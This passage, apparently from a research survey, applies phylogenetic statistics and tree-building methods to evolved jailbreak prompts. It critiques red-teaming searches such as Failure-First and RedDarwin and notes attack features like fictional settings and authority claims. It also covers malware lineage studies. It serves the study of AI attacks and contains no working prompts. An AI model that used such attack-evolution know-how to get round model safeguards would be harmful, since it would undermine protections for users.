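Schraiber, Edge and Pennell (2024), in *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes*, confirmed the failure with two clades of 100 species each and corrected it with a technique from human genetics. They added the first eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which separates the two clades, as a variable in the regression. This controlled false positives even when the jumps were large. On trees with many levels of branching, a few eigenvectors could not replace generalised least squares, because they left recent relationships uncorrected.

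The technique discards the comparison between the two clades and uses only the differences within them. That would work for a greeting that appears and disappears within both clades. But if every prompt in one clade has the greeting and no prompt in the other does, the greeting is identical to the variable the technique adds, and the regression cannot estimate the greeting's effect.

### A faulty model or missing evidence?

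Boyko and Beaulieu attribute the false correlations to a misspecified model, in which researchers have left out a plausible explanation. In Darwin's scenario, the traits seem to change quickly in one part of the tree and hardly at all elsewhere. The independent model fits this badly because it has only one rate for each type of change. The correlated model's rates can vary, but only with the other trait. It therefore fits better even if the rates differ for an unrelated reason.

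A result about a different test supports this diagnosis. *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation* (2014) examined a method for detecting traits that make lineages split into new species more often. When the researchers shuffled a trait among the whales 1,000 times, the method found a significant effect every time. The likelier explanation is that some whale lineages split faster than others for reasons unrelated to the trait, which the method's baseline does not allow for. Shared ancestry can't easily explain the result, because shuffling removes the trait's inheritance. An analysis of which features give prompts many descendants could fail in the same way, since a search breeds some families much more than others.

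As a remedy, Boyko and Beaulieu propose a model in which the traits are independent but lineages can switch between two hidden rate classes, one of which has faster changes. "Being a mammal" could be such a class. To test it, they added two species to Darwin's scenario, one with only the first trait and one with only the second. They put these exceptions outside the clade, inside it, or in both places. The table gives the evidence ratio, which is the correlated model's weight divided by the competing model's. They treat a ratio above 2.7 as meaningful support.

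| Where the exceptions were | Correlated model against plain independent model | Correlated model against hidden-rate model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the clade | 59.51 | 2.43 |
| Inside the clade | 78.16 | 3.21 |
| Both | 11.44 | 0.22 |

The hidden-rate model removed most of the support for a link, although 3.21 is still above Boyko and Beaulieu's threshold. In the original version of Darwin's scenario, the correlated model still beat it by 8.8 AIC points. For that scenario, Boyko and Beaulieu then designed a simpler hidden-rate model that treats the two traits as interchangeable. The simpler model beat the correlated model in both the original and altered versions. In the unreplicated burst, it did far worse than the correlated model, while the full hidden-rate model was only about one point behind.

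Another of their models goes further by leaving out any combination of traits that no species has. In Darwin's scenario, no species has just one of the traits. Pagel's correlated model still has to estimate how fast lineages would leave those missing combinations, and in the dataset they examined, rates from 0.1 to 100 fitted almost equally well. Without the missing combinations, the independent and correlated models become identical, so the merged model can't test whether the traits are linked. It received 99.7% of the weight in Darwin's scenario and all of it in the unreplicated burst.

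Including hidden rates removes false confidence without adding evidence. Both columns of the table use the same species and traits, and only the rival explanation differs. A ratio near 1 means the data can't separate the two explanations, so it doesn't show that the link is absent. Boyko and Beaulieu accept this limit, writing that "no amount of methodological massaging" will give a satisfying test of two traits that each arose once and define the same clade.

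### Rival events and causal graphs

Uyeda and colleagues prefer to treat the one-off event as an explicit rival explanation. In their simplest version, each trait jumped once on the branch between two clades, and the traits are otherwise unrelated. The traits should then show no relationship within either clade, whereas if one trait affects the other, the relationship should also appear within the clades. A researcher could check this for the length of a fictional setting, which can vary among related prompts, but not for the presence of a setting that every prompt in the family has.

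Uyeda and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to published data on 22 lizard species. The original study had concluded that muscle composition depends on how a species escapes predators, but much of the signal came from horned lizards, which are unusual in many other ways. Uyeda and colleagues fitted a model that combined the escape hypothesis with jumps that could occur anywhere on the tree, and escape behaviour still explained part of the variation. When they added a rival hypothesis with a single change in the horned lizards, it received the most weight. They could separate the two hypotheses partly because a species from another genus had the same escape behaviour without such extreme muscles.

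They also want researchers to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, before choosing a method. Their example is about birds, but it also applies to prompts. Suppose that length lowers success, fictional settings raise it, and longer prompts have more settings. If greater length leads the rewriting model to add settings, the full effect of length includes the benefit of those settings, and an ordinary regression on length alone is correct. If the settings instead make prompts longer, the researcher has to adjust for the settings, or for ancestry if nobody recorded the settings and related prompts tend to share them. Both graphs can produce the same data, so researchers have to choose between them using knowledge of how the search writes prompts.

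Testing features in pairs can mislead even when they arise many times. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 sets of three genes in which the third was linked to each of the other two, which had no direct link to each other. Pagel's test still found a significant link between those two in 76% of cases. A model of all three genes together did not have this problem. Similarly, a greeting could look like a cause of success because it often accompanies a fictional setting.

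The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Both add explanations in which something other than the trait changed in one part of the tree, and both concede that some datasets cannot resolve the question. For a feature that arose only once, it matters little which camp is right about the source of the error.

### What this means for root features

If no descendant has lost a feature of the root, every attack has it. A simple regression estimates a feature's effect by dividing its covariance with success by its own variance. When the feature never varies, both are zero and the effect is undefined. Using the family tree doesn't help, because every contrast for the feature is also zero, and Pagel's test has no gains or losses from which to estimate a rate. For example, all sixteen prompts in the invented tree are in the same language, so the tree is equally compatible with the attack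 failing in any other language and with the language not mattering.

Liu and colleagues left such features out of their study of bacteria. They started with 6,505 genes and dropped those present in more than 99% or fewer than 1% of the genomes, which left 3,786. This is sensible, but a gene that nearly every bacterium has may well be one that bacteria can't live without. The same filter applied to attack features could remove the one on which every attack depends.

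Some logs contain only successful attacks, which creates more features of this kind. Without its three failures, every prompt in the invented tree has a fictional setting and every prompt succeeds. Adding attacks from other seeds would restore some variation, but a feature that separates one family from all the others still has only one replicate.

A few exceptions can be more informative than many ordinary descendants. In Boyko and Beaulieu's table, the evidence went against a link when just four of the roughly 100 species had one trait without the other. When testing whether a feature is linked to success, the useful exceptions are prompts that have the feature but fail and prompts that lack it but succeed. These exceptions need checking because a judge's mistake can produce either kind. A single failed prompt on a distant branch, if wrongly judged successful, would look like an independent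 origin of success.

Before running any test, researchers can mark both traits on the tree to look for exceptions and repeated origins. *Inferring Methionine Sulfoxidation and serine Phosphorylation crosstalk from Phylogenetic analyses* did this for two features of a protein and ruled out Darwin's scenario because the features' distribution across species did not fit a single shared origin.

If the tree shows only one origin, the remaining question is about cases outside the tree. Uyeda and colleagues point out that the question of whether milk and middle ear bones are correlated depends on which organisms are meant. The two are obviously correlated among living animals, so no test is necessary. But there is no sample of the animals that might have evolved one without the other. With prompts, a researcher can write the missing version, with the greeting but not the fictional setting, and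 send it to the target.

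## Recorded lineages: what logs of evolved attacks have shown

If a red-teaming program logs each prompt's parents, the log can provide the parent-child comparisons, repeated origins and exceptions needed for the statistics. Its usefulness depends on what the program saves and on whether features and outcomes varied during the search.

### What a log needs to contain

Research on evolved code offers a good model for logging evolved attacks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects 121 runs of four systems that use language models to improve code. Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 10,672 programs, each with its full source, its parents, the operator that made it, its scores and error messages, and the exact input the language model received. The dataset excludes any run that could not be repeated with its original scoring program.

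A log of evolved attacks should list all of each prompt's parents, because a feature inherited from an unlisted parent looks new. It should name the mutation operator, since some operators add the same feature every time. It should include each prompt's full text so that researchers can check for features nobody was looking for during the search. Several scores per prompt help researchers distinguish improvement from luck. The log should also include the children that the search discarded.

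Most edits in EvoTrace changed several things at once. A language model sorted the edits into nine categories, and 67.4% of the edits fell into two or more. If rewrites of prompts are similar, most parent-child pairs will mix the effects of several changes. The systems mostly adjusted numbers in the code, but edits that added or removed an external library had the best odds of a higher score, at 3.58 times the usual odds. That figure comes from only 104 edits, in the one category where the language model's labels failed a check against a human's.

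In a typical EvoTrace run, about 30% of the lines added were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually only a few iterations before. Restoring deleted lines wastes effort in a search, but it could help researchers trace causes. If a greeting disappears from a lineage of prompts and later returns, each change gives researchers another parent and child to compare. They could make these comparisons only if the log kept the text of every intermediate prompt.

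Saved inputs can also be reused. For each of 36 programs that had set a new best score, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a language model the original input ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Repeating the input that led to a successful attack would likewise produce new siblings of that prompt, and comparing siblings avoids the errors that arise when a parent scored well by chance.

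### Archives that keep only survivors

One of the four systems in EvoTrace rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 candidates, so an archive of only the candidates it kept would omit about four-fifths of what it tried.

Suppose a language model adds a greeting to 800 of 1,000 new prompts, and one prompt in ten succeeds with or without a greeting. The greeting makes no difference, but 80 of the 100 successful prompts kept in the archive have one. Someone with only the archive could mistake this for a strong pattern, because they couldn't see that 80% of the 900 discarded prompts also have a greeting.

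Keeping only survivors can also create a correlation between unrelated features, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. Suppose a fictional setting and a claim of authority each appear in half of 400 prompts, independently of each other, and either one is enough for success. The 100 prompts with neither feature fail and disappear. Among the 300 that remain, every prompt without the setting has the claim of authority, compared with only half of those with the setting. The two features are now negatively correlated, although the search combined them at random.

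If a log leaves out discarded attack methods, a part that two later methods inherited from one of them could easily seem to have two independent origins. RedDarwin, the system that evolves whole attack methods, once combined two methods into a new one, then discarded it because it scored 36.5%, 24 points below the better parent. Ma and colleagues report that two later combinations reused part of the discarded method, and one of them succeeded on every request and target used in development. They could trace the connection because they had kept records of failures.

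Software for keeping full records already exists. Dolson, Rodruigez-Papa and Moreno (2024), in *Phylotrack*, describe free libraries that build a family tree while a simulation runs. The simulation reports each birth, with the parent's identifier, and each removal. By default, Phylotrack saves memory by deleting branches with no surviving members, so failed prompts are lost unless they have surviving descendants. Users can turn this off, and they have little reason not to when a search tests only a few thousand prompts. A more serious limitation is that Phylotrack allows only one parent per item, so it cannot fully record a search like Shelar and Desell's, in which a prompt can have two or three parents.

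### Does varied ancestry help a search?

A complete tree also lets researchers measure how varied a population's ancestry is. Ordinary measures of diversity count distinct types, whereas phylogenetic diversity reflects how distantly the members are related. One version is the average number of parent-child links between pairs of surviving members. Five children of one parent, all of different types, average 2 links, while a population with only two types can average 6 if its members come from distant branches.

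Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, tested whether this kind of diversity predicts success. They tried five ways of choosing parents on five problems. On the main problem, a test of how well a search explores many paths, they repeated each method 50 times for 500,000 generations. They then calculated the transfer entropy from diversity to fitness,

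$$I(Y_t\,;\,X_{t-k} \mid Y_{t-k}),$$

where $Y_t$ is fitness at generation $t$ and $X_{t-k}$ is diversity $k$ generations earlier. It measures how much the earlier diversity helps to predict fitness once the earlier fitness is already known.

For the three methods designed to preserve diversity, phylogenetic diversity predicted later fitness on the main problem much better than the number of types did, even tens of thousands of generations ahead. Both measures were much weaker predictors on the four more complex problems, although phylogenetic diversity did better wherever there was a clear difference. Among runs of the same method, those with more phylogenetic diversity did not consistently end with higher fitness. A pilot study had found a strong correlation for one method, but the correlation disappeared when Hernandez and colleagues repeated the experiment.

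Some evidence suggests that varied ancestry helps a search, but none of it comes from prompts. The benefit for tracing causes is clearer, because features have had more chances to arise separately when the surviving prompts come from distant branches.

### The Failure-First run

Failure-First, a red-teaming project that also sells commercial services, has described a small attack search in unusual detail. The program started with ten seeds, two from each of five families of attack, and made 40 changes with seven mutation operators. It tested the new prompts on two free models with limited safety training, and its judge only looked for keywords that signal a refusal. The program kept a prompt if its success rate was at least as high as both its parent's and the seeds' starting average. It kept 39 of the 40, and the longest lineages reached four generations.

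This was a low bar. The program originally required an improvement, but nine of the ten seeds already scored 100%, so it soon rejected everything. Failure-First then changed the rule to accept ties. The scores were also based on little data. The seeds' starting average came from 11 usable tests on two other models. During the search, 26 of the 80 calls to the target models hit rate limits, which left many prompts with a verdict from only one model.

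In a separate lineage analysis, Failure-First reports that a few seeds produced most of the descendants. According to its summary, three seeds accounted for 74.4% of the kept prompts, but its table lists 11, 8 and 6 descendants for those seeds, or 25 of 39 (64.1%). The table also lists 17 direct children of seeds, though the run had only 13 first-generation prompts. One possible cause is the naming system, which reuses the seeds' numbers for evolved prompts and adds only a generation suffix, so a script could easily mistake a descendant for a seed.

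Failure-First looks for properties of the productive seeds that would explain their success, but seeds can also end up with uneven shares of descendants by chance. If every prompt in the population is equally likely to be the next parent, and the program keeps every child, a lineage of two prompts is twice as likely to grow next as a lineage with only its seed. A seed that happens to have a child early therefore tends to end up with more descendants.

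When the population has $n$ prompts, a particular seed escapes being chosen with probability $(n-1)/n$. The chance that it is still childless when the population has grown from 10 to 49 is

$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{47}{48}=\frac{9}{48}\approx 0.19,$$

so on average about 1.9 of the ten seeds have no descendants. In the long run, the largest of the ten lineages has an average share of

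$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{10}\right)\approx 29\%.$$

At 49 prompts the average is slightly lower, at 27%. The table compares this model with the actual run.

| | Average with equal chances | Failure-First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest lineage, including its seed | 13.3 of 49 | 12 of 49 |
| Descendants of the three largest lineages | 26 of 39 | 25 of 39 |
| Seeds with no descendants | 1.9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
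| Prompts in generations 1, 2, 3, and 4 or later | 16, 13, 7, 3 | 13, 16, 7, 3 |

The match is very close. Even the mistaken 74.4%, or 29 prompts, would be only three above the average. The skew therefore isn't evidence that some seeds were better ancestors, though small differences between seeds are still possible.

The calculation assumes that each prompt was equally likely to be chosen as a parent, because Failure-First does not report how the program chose parents. This is reasonable if the program chose by score, since nearly all the prompts were tied at 100%. A different rule, such as one that favoured recent prompts, would change the calculation.

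The one sign of real selection is that the two seeds with no surviving children came from the same family, which would happen only one time in nine for a random pair. Attacks in this family need a conversation with several turns, but the program sent only the opening message. One seed had a child that scored 0%, the only prompt the program discarded. The other scored 0% itself and never became a parent. Failure-First takes this as confirmation that selection worked, but a seed has a 19% chance of never becoming a parent anyway. At most, the result shows that the test did not suit these attacks.

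### Convergence or copying?

Failure-First concluded that lineages from different families were evolving towards the same effective combination of structural elements. It checked each prompt for five such elements, including a request for a particular output format and a claim of authority. The average rose steadily from 1.8 elements per prompt in the seeds to 3.7 in the fourth generation, although that generation had only three prompts.

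The mutation operators could have produced this trend without selection. Two operators that add elements counted in the analysis made 12 of the 40 changes. Another, which merges two prompts and can move an element from one lineage to another, made 11. Since the program kept almost every child, the elements would have accumulated even if they had no effect on the target models. Similarly, *Code Evolution Graphs* (2025) reports that evolved programs became steadily longer in searches where a language model rewrote the code.

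In biology, features count as convergent only if they arose independently, and a feature that a merging operator copies from one lineage to another arose only once. Failure-First acknowledges that convergence might not have appeared without this operator. Its main example is a pair of prompts from different families that share a sentence almost word for word, which suggests copying. The lineage analysis also traces only one parent for each prompt, so the tree omits the other source of every merged prompt.

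A follow-up by Failure-First compared the 39 kept prompts with its catalogue of known attacks. None belonged to any of six recently described families, and Failure-First concluded that the program had stayed within the limits set by its seeds and operators. However, it described about 11 of the prompts (28%) as a new type, a hybrid of two seed families. The merging operator also produced 11 prompts, but it is unclear from the summary whether these are the same ones.

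This run could not show which elements make an attack succeed, because every kept prompt in every generation scored 100%. Failure-First says that its keyword judge overstates success by a factor of 2 to 12, and that no success rate from the run is valid until a better judge has graded the answers. It also lists the single run, the permissive targets and the lack of a control group as limitations. Failure-First's *The Asymmetry Problem*, an article about the same system, describes the evolved attacks as "more effective than their parents", but the lineage analysis does not support that claim.

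### Two missing controls

*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes the neutral shadow model, a standard way for researchers who simulate evolution to find out what would happen without selection. The model is a copy of a simulation that is as similar as possible but has selection turned off. Earlier studies of Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, had counted a species as significant once its activity, a running measure of its success, passed an arbitrary threshold of 10. Activity levels between 10 and 50 were almost as common in the shadow model as in the original simulation, so only levels above 50 were good evidence of adaptation.

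A shadow run of a prompt search would use the same seeds and operators but choose parents and survivors at random. This would take little compute because it needs no answers from the target model. If prompts in a shadow run of Failure-First's search also rose from 1.8 elements to 3.7, selection would not be needed to explain the increase. If they levelled off at 2.5, the claim of convergence would be much stronger.

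Another control turns off inheritance. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compares runs in which every new prompt is a rewrite of the original seed with runs in which each new prompt is a rewrite of the best one so far. It uses ordinary tasks, such as sorting customer queries, and sets the same limit on evaluations for both. Inheritance raised accuracy by an average of 24 percentage points across the seven main tasks. Text kept from the parent explains only part of this gain. The rewriting model also receives a different set of failures after each improvement, and it can solve the task in several small steps.

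This control is rare. Yang and Shi cite their own audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, which found that none had been compared with an equally large random search or a search that always returned to the seed. In studies of attacks, the control would also remove inheritance as a reason for features to occur together. If a fictional setting appeared in 30 separate rewrites of one seed that lacked it, the setting would have arisen 30 times. The rewriting model would still produce some combinations of features more often than others.

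### Reused mechanisms in RedDarwin

RedDarwin provides better data than the Failure-First run. Its success rates varied widely. The judge, a language model, agreed with one human rater on 95% of a sample of 100 answers and with another on 96%. Ma and colleagues analysed the version histories of the 65 attack methods that the system retained.

Of the 168 revisions found to coincide with measured improvements, 142 were still present in the final methods. Most methods had accumulated several. The earliest lasting revisions tended to change how the method represented or framed the request, while later ones tended to refine the required output, the search procedure or the way the parts fitted together. A feature near the base of these lineages is therefore more likely to concern representation or framing. That does not make it more important, because the order may reflect what the AI agent tends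 to try first.

Later versions were not always stronger. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues put four methods through four rounds of revision. Three improved on their first revised version, though one did so only after setbacks. The fourth peaked before the final round. A feature can therefore survive to the end of a lineage even if the method was stronger without it.

To analyze reuse, Ma and colleagues broke the 65 methods down into 364 distinct mechanisms, of which 340 appear in only one method and 24 in two or more. Yet 53 of the methods contain at least one mechanism that also occurs in a method made in a different way, for example by combination rather than revision. The most common mechanisms were not consistently associated with stronger attacks. The researchers suggest that a mechanism's value depends on the rest of the method, which is plausible, but their data can't distinguish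 that from other explanations.

Each score measures a whole method, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one mechanism. For each of the 20 most reused mechanisms, the methods that contain it average above 52% success, compared with 47.3% for revised methods as a whole. But methods made by combination averaged 84%, and newly invented ones averaged 83%, so any mechanism common in those two groups will have a high average even if it has no effect. The highest average of the 20, 97.5%, is for a mechanism that appears in only two methods.

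The rule for choosing parents adds to the problem. RedDarwin rates each potential parent by the success of its offspring and gives both parents equal credit. If a parent's offspring have success rates $R_1, \ldots, R_k$, its average rating is

$$\frac{1+R_1+\cdots+R_k}{2+k}.$$

Suppose a combination of methods A and B succeeds 90% of the time, entirely because of what it inherited from A. Both parents then have a rating of 0.63, while a method never used as a parent has 0.5. B is therefore more likely to be a parent again, and its mechanisms can spread by hitchhiking. Ratings like these also tend to concentrate ancestry in a few methods. One method was a parent in seven of the 15 combinations, so the 15 are not independent tests of the mechanisms they contain.

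The inventory of mechanisms also covers only retained methods. The system discarded just seven of its 72 candidates, so this bias is milder than in most archives. Still, the inventory does not show whether a mechanism was more common among the successes than among the failures.

### No formal comparative analysis so far

No published study appears to apply independent contrasts, phylogenetic regression or Pagel's test to a family of attack prompts, though one may exist under a different name. The nearest work has other aims. *Claudini* traces the lineage of attack algorithms developed by AI agents to describe the agents' strategies and mistakes. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses methods from genetics to build trees of language models, treating prompts as genes. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes evolutionary attacks by what they optimise and how they vary their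 prompts.

The existing data from these two attack searches could not fill the gap. Failure-First's log has a tree, but its evolved prompts do not vary in success. RedDarwin's do, but most of its mechanisms occur only once. A suitable dataset would need many seeds, a target that refuses often enough for scores to differ, repeated tests of each prompt, and a complete record of the failures.

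## Reconstructed lineages: inferring ancestry when no log exists

People share attack prompts on forums and chat servers without recording which earlier prompts they altered. Anyone who wants a family tree of these attacks has to infer it from the texts, and sometimes from the dates they appeared.

The inference can be very simple. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a benchmark for attack detectors, researchers compared the first 150 characters of attacks collected in the wild with those of 76 known prompts. They treated each match as a version of the known prompt and dropped 18 whose dates did not fit. That was enough to keep the benchmark in a sensible order, but the rule misses copies with a new first sentence and links prompts that share only an opening.

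### From distances to a tree

More thorough methods measure the distance between every pair of texts and build a tree from the results. Suppose prompts A and B come from one lost ancestor, and C and D from another. The branches leading to A, B, C and D have lengths 1, 6, 2 and 3, and the two ancestors are 1 unit apart. B's branch is long because someone rewrote it heavily. A researcher would see only the distances between the four prompts:

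| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| B | | 9 | 10 |
| C | | | 5 |

UPGMA, a method from 1958 whose full name is the unweighted pair group method with arithmetic mean, repeatedly joins whatever is closest:

1. A and C are closest, at 4. Join them and place their ancestor halfway, at a height of 2.
2. This pair is 5 from D on average and 8 from B, while B and D are 10 apart. Join D to the pair, at a height of 2.5.
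3. B is 8.67 from the other three on average. Join it last, at a height of 4.33.

The resulting tree wrongly separates B from its sister A and places it as an outlier. UPGMA assumes that all branches change at the same rate, so it treats a heavily rewritten prompt as a distant relative.

Neighbour joining, published in 1987, allows different rates. It adjusts each distance for how far the two items are from everything else. If $r$ items remain, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $S_i$ is the sum of the distances from $i$ to the other items, the method joins the pair with the lowest value of

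$$Q_{ij} = (r-2)\,D_{ij} - S_i - S_j.$$

For the same four prompts:

1. The sums are 16 for A, 26 for B, 18 for C and 20 for D. For A and B, $Q = 2\times7-16-26 = -28$. C and D also score −28, and every other pair scores −26. Join A and B. (Joining C and D would produce the same tree.)
2. The branch to A has length $\frac{7}{2}+\frac{16-26}{4}=1$, which leaves 6 for B.
3. Replace A and B with their ancestor, which is $(4+9-7)/2 = 3$ from C and $(5+10-7)/2 = 4$ from D.
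4. Three items can connect in only one way, with branches of 2 to C, 3 to D and 1 to the ancestor of A and B.

This recovers every branch exactly, but only because the distances in the example, unlike distances between real texts, are exact sums of branch lengths.

Neighbour joining also leaves the tree without a root, so it doesn't show which end is oldest. One remedy is to include an outgroup, an item known to be more distantly related than the rest, and put the root on its branch. Another is to put the root at the midpoint of the longest path. In the example, the longest path runs from B to D and its midpoint lies on B's branch, so midpoint rooting would make B an outsider again.

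### Descent, copying and independent invention

Two prompts can be similar because they have a common ancestor, because someone copied a passage from one into the other, or because two people independently had the same idea. A table of distances between prompts isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Researchers who study malicious software (malware) have long had to infer ancestry without a log. Gupta, Kuppili and colleagues (2007), in *Characterizing Malcode Evolution*, sorted malware into 702 families using an antivirus company's written descriptions. They acknowledged that two similar programs might share code or might only exploit the same weaknesses. They drew each link from the program discovered earlier to the one discovered later, so a link's direction did not establish that one program descended from the other.

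Trees of language models built from the models' outputs have the same weakness. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, reports that one such method, PhyloLM, rates unrelated models as closer if they come from the same laboratory, because such models behave alike. Ritch avoids this by comparing the models' weights, the internal numbers set by training. Prompts have no equivalent of weights, because the text a prompt inherits is also the text that acts on the target.

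Evidence of common ancestry can also fade. Ritch found that two training runs that began with identical weights ended 1.55 apart, on a scale where unrelated models are about 1.57 apart. Two prompts that descend from the same seed through many rewrites might likewise have nothing recognisable in common.

### MalTree

*MalTree* (Amalan, Smaragdakis and Viering, 2026) is the largest test of tree-building on attack software. The researchers collected 103,883 malware samples from 538 families and described each by its code, its behaviour when run and an image of its memory. A neural network trained to recognise the families compressed each description into a list of numbers. The researchers then built trees from the distances between the lists.

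Amalan and colleagues used dates to check their trees. Nobody knows the true tree, and these lists have no positions to resample, which is how biologists often check trees built from genetic sequences. They assumed that, of two samples with the same immediate parent, the one on the shorter branch should be older. They compared this predicted order with the year each sample first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The order matched for 87.1% of pairs when they used neighbour joining with the oldest sample as the outgroup, but for only 63.1% with midpoint rooting. With UPGMA, it matched for 86.0%.

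UPGMA's score is puzzling because the method puts all tips at the same distance from the root, so two siblings always have branches of equal length and there is nothing to compare. Perhaps many siblings appeared in the same year and the calculation counted those ties as matches. That would explain why UPGMA's score fell to 56.9% when the researchers compared months, while neighbour joining still scored 85.3%. If so, neighbour joining's branch lengths contain information about order, but the yearly scores overstate both methods' accuracy. The test also can't show whether two samples are siblings, only which is older.

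For that, Amalan and colleagues looked at documented cases. Their tree gave five families as descendants of Mirai, malware whose leaked source code produced many variants. All five have some documented connection to Mirai, but the closest of them, Bashlite, is older. *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* (Jeon, Kim and Lim, 2025) dates Bashlite to August 2014 and Mirai to August 2016, and Amalan and colleagues cite a history in which Mirai's developers borrowed Bashlite's scanning code. The two families are therefore connected by copying rather than descent, and the tree reverses the direction.

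Another of the five, MooBot, shows that descendants can look very different from their ancestors. The lists of functions that MooBot and Mirai import or export overlap by only 4%, largely because their developers built them with different tools. Yet MooBot has 14 of Mirai's 37 distinctive functions under the same names. Similarly, a long, unusual phrase that appears word for word in two prompts may be better evidence of a connection than their overall similarity, although it could be a copied passage.

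The tree also had clear failures:

- Several programs from the group behind the Conti ransomware have a documented history of shared code, but the tree scattered them. It linked three of them to Mirai, which attacks a different kind of device.
- It linked SmokeLoader, a program that installs other malware, to five families that it delivers but did not give rise to.
- It gave a family of password-stealing tools 22 links, which Amalan and colleagues attribute to generic functions that many kinds of malware have.

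The false links were not reliably longer than the true ones. Those shown for the password stealers had distances from 4.5 to 14.1, while the five Mirai links ranged from 9.6 to 20.8, so discarding long links would keep many of the mistakes. Distance methods connect everything they are given, and Amalan and colleagues say nobody has a principled threshold for deciding which links to believe.

### Lessons from software with a known history

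Earlier researchers tested their methods on ordinary software, whose version history is public. *Towards Automatic Software Lineage Inference* (Jang, Woo and Brumley, 2013) used 1,777 ordinary programs and 114 pieces of malware with known lineages. When the versions formed a single line, the system was 95.8% accurate for ordinary software and 97.8% for malware. Accuracy fell to 84.0% and 72.0% when lines branched and merged, which is closer to how prompts evolve.

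Jang and colleagues ran their tests both with the true root and with a root the system inferred. Two of their measures show how much a wrong root distorts the order of versions. Inversions are pairs of versions in the wrong order. Edit distance to monotonicity is the smallest number of versions that must be removed to leave the rest in the right order. If a method starts a line of four versions with the second and returns 2, 1, 3, 4, one of the six pairs is inverted, and removing one version fixes the order. If it starts with the last and returns 4, 3, 2, 1, all six pairs are inverted, and three versions must be removed. A measure that ignored direction would still give the reversed line a perfect score, because every version has the right neighbours.

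Because software tends to grow, Jang and colleagues tried inferring which program came first from a distance that counts each deleted feature as 2 and each added feature as 1. The distance from a program with three features to one with four, two of them shared, is then 4, while the distance in the other direction is 5, so the smaller program is more likely to be the ancestor. This could work for prompts if rewriting usually makes them longer, but it would get the lineage backwards for any search that shortens them.

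*Malware Lineage in the Wild* (Ul Haq, Chica and colleagues, 2017) tested a later method on 631 releases of 13 open-source programs and put 95% of pairs in the right order on average. The method chose the wrong root for two programs, both times picking the second-oldest version. Its most common error was to judge a version closer to the one after next than to its immediate successor. The result was much lower, at 64%, for Notepad++, the only program whose development branched and merged.

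Ul Haq and colleagues also found that most samples in malware collections are repackaged copies. One family's 1,354 samples included only six versions. Prompt collections probably contain many trivial copies too, and merging them before building a tree would avoid some phylogenetic pseudoreplication.

### Sorting evolved prompts into families

Shelar and Desell provide the closest test on attack prompts. They took 3,139 prompts from earlier runs of their search and grouped them by text similarity, without using the record of each prompt's parents. Grouping is simpler than building a tree because it only requires determining which prompts belong together.

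They compared two measures of distance. One uses MiniLM, a small model that turns each prompt into an embedding, and depends on the angle between two embeddings. The other uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. If $P(p \to q)$ is the model's score for whether prompt $p$ implies prompt $q$, the distance is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,P(p \to q) + P(q \to p)\,],$$

which is small only when each prompt seems to imply the other.

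They then applied density clustering, which links prompts within a set distance of each other and treats connected prompts as one group if they have enough close neighbours. To check the groups, they labelled prompts by seed topic. Under MiniLM, 39 of the 2,358 grouped prompts (1.7%) were in a group that belonged to another topic, compared with 1,549 of 1,921 (80.6%) under the implication measure.

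Chains of intermediate prompts caused the difference. Suppose a question about bank fraud is close to a vague question about crime, which is close to a question about burglary. Density clustering puts all three in one group, even if the fraud and burglary questions aren't similar. A few such intermediate prompts can join whole families. The implication measure rated fewer pairs as close than MiniLM did, yet it linked 61% of the prompts into one connected group, compared with 11% under MiniLM.

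The implication measure can also produce distances that no tree could match. On a tree, the path from one prompt to another can't be longer than a detour through a third. In random checks, the implication measure broke this rule 0.34% of the time, and in the worst case the direct distance exceeded the detour by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. MiniLM broke the rule 0.01% of the time, by tiny amounts.

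Another grouping method avoids chains by comparing each prompt with a single representative of the group. This reduced off-topic membership to 0.14% under MiniLM and 6.6% under the implication measure. Chains can form under MiniLM too. The largest group contained 14% of the grouped prompts at a distance limit of 0.10, 54% at 0.15 and 96% at 0.20. Shelar and Desell could choose a suitable limit because they had topic labels to check against, which a collection of attacks from the wild would lack.

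Some bridges between families reflect real ancestry, because the search can make a child from parents in different families. That child belongs between the families, but merging everything on either side of it is a mistake.

The low error rate under MiniLM overstates how well the method recovers families. Off-topic membership counts prompts that are wrongly grouped together but ignores relatives that are wrongly separated, so putting every prompt in its own group would score zero. Density clustering on MiniLM embeddings produced 167 groups, though the runs began from 50 seeds, and left a quarter of the prompts ungrouped. Shelar and Desell assigned topic labels by combining parent links with similarity to the nearest seed and reviewing 1,492 doubtful cases by hand, so the labels don't reflect ancestry alone. Measuring that similarity with another embedding model may also have favoured MiniLM.

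Ungrouped prompts can also be close relatives. In the main experiment, combining the implication measure with density clustering left ungrouped 70 of the prompts that scored at least 0.9. These 70 came from only seven seed topics, and 34 of them came from a single one. In the run that Shelar and Desell inspected, the ungrouped prompts included paraphrases of that seed. Anyone who treated ungrouped prompts as unrelated would have counted those paraphrases as separate discoveries.

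### Choosing a text distance

A distance measure that sorts prompts well by topic may be bad at inferring their ancestry. Embeddings reflect meaning, so they place two independently written prompts on the same subject close together. Measures of shared wording are better at detecting copied passages, but a language model can replace nearly all the words in a single rewrite. It therefore makes sense to build one tree with each kind of distance and rely mainly on the branches that appear in both.

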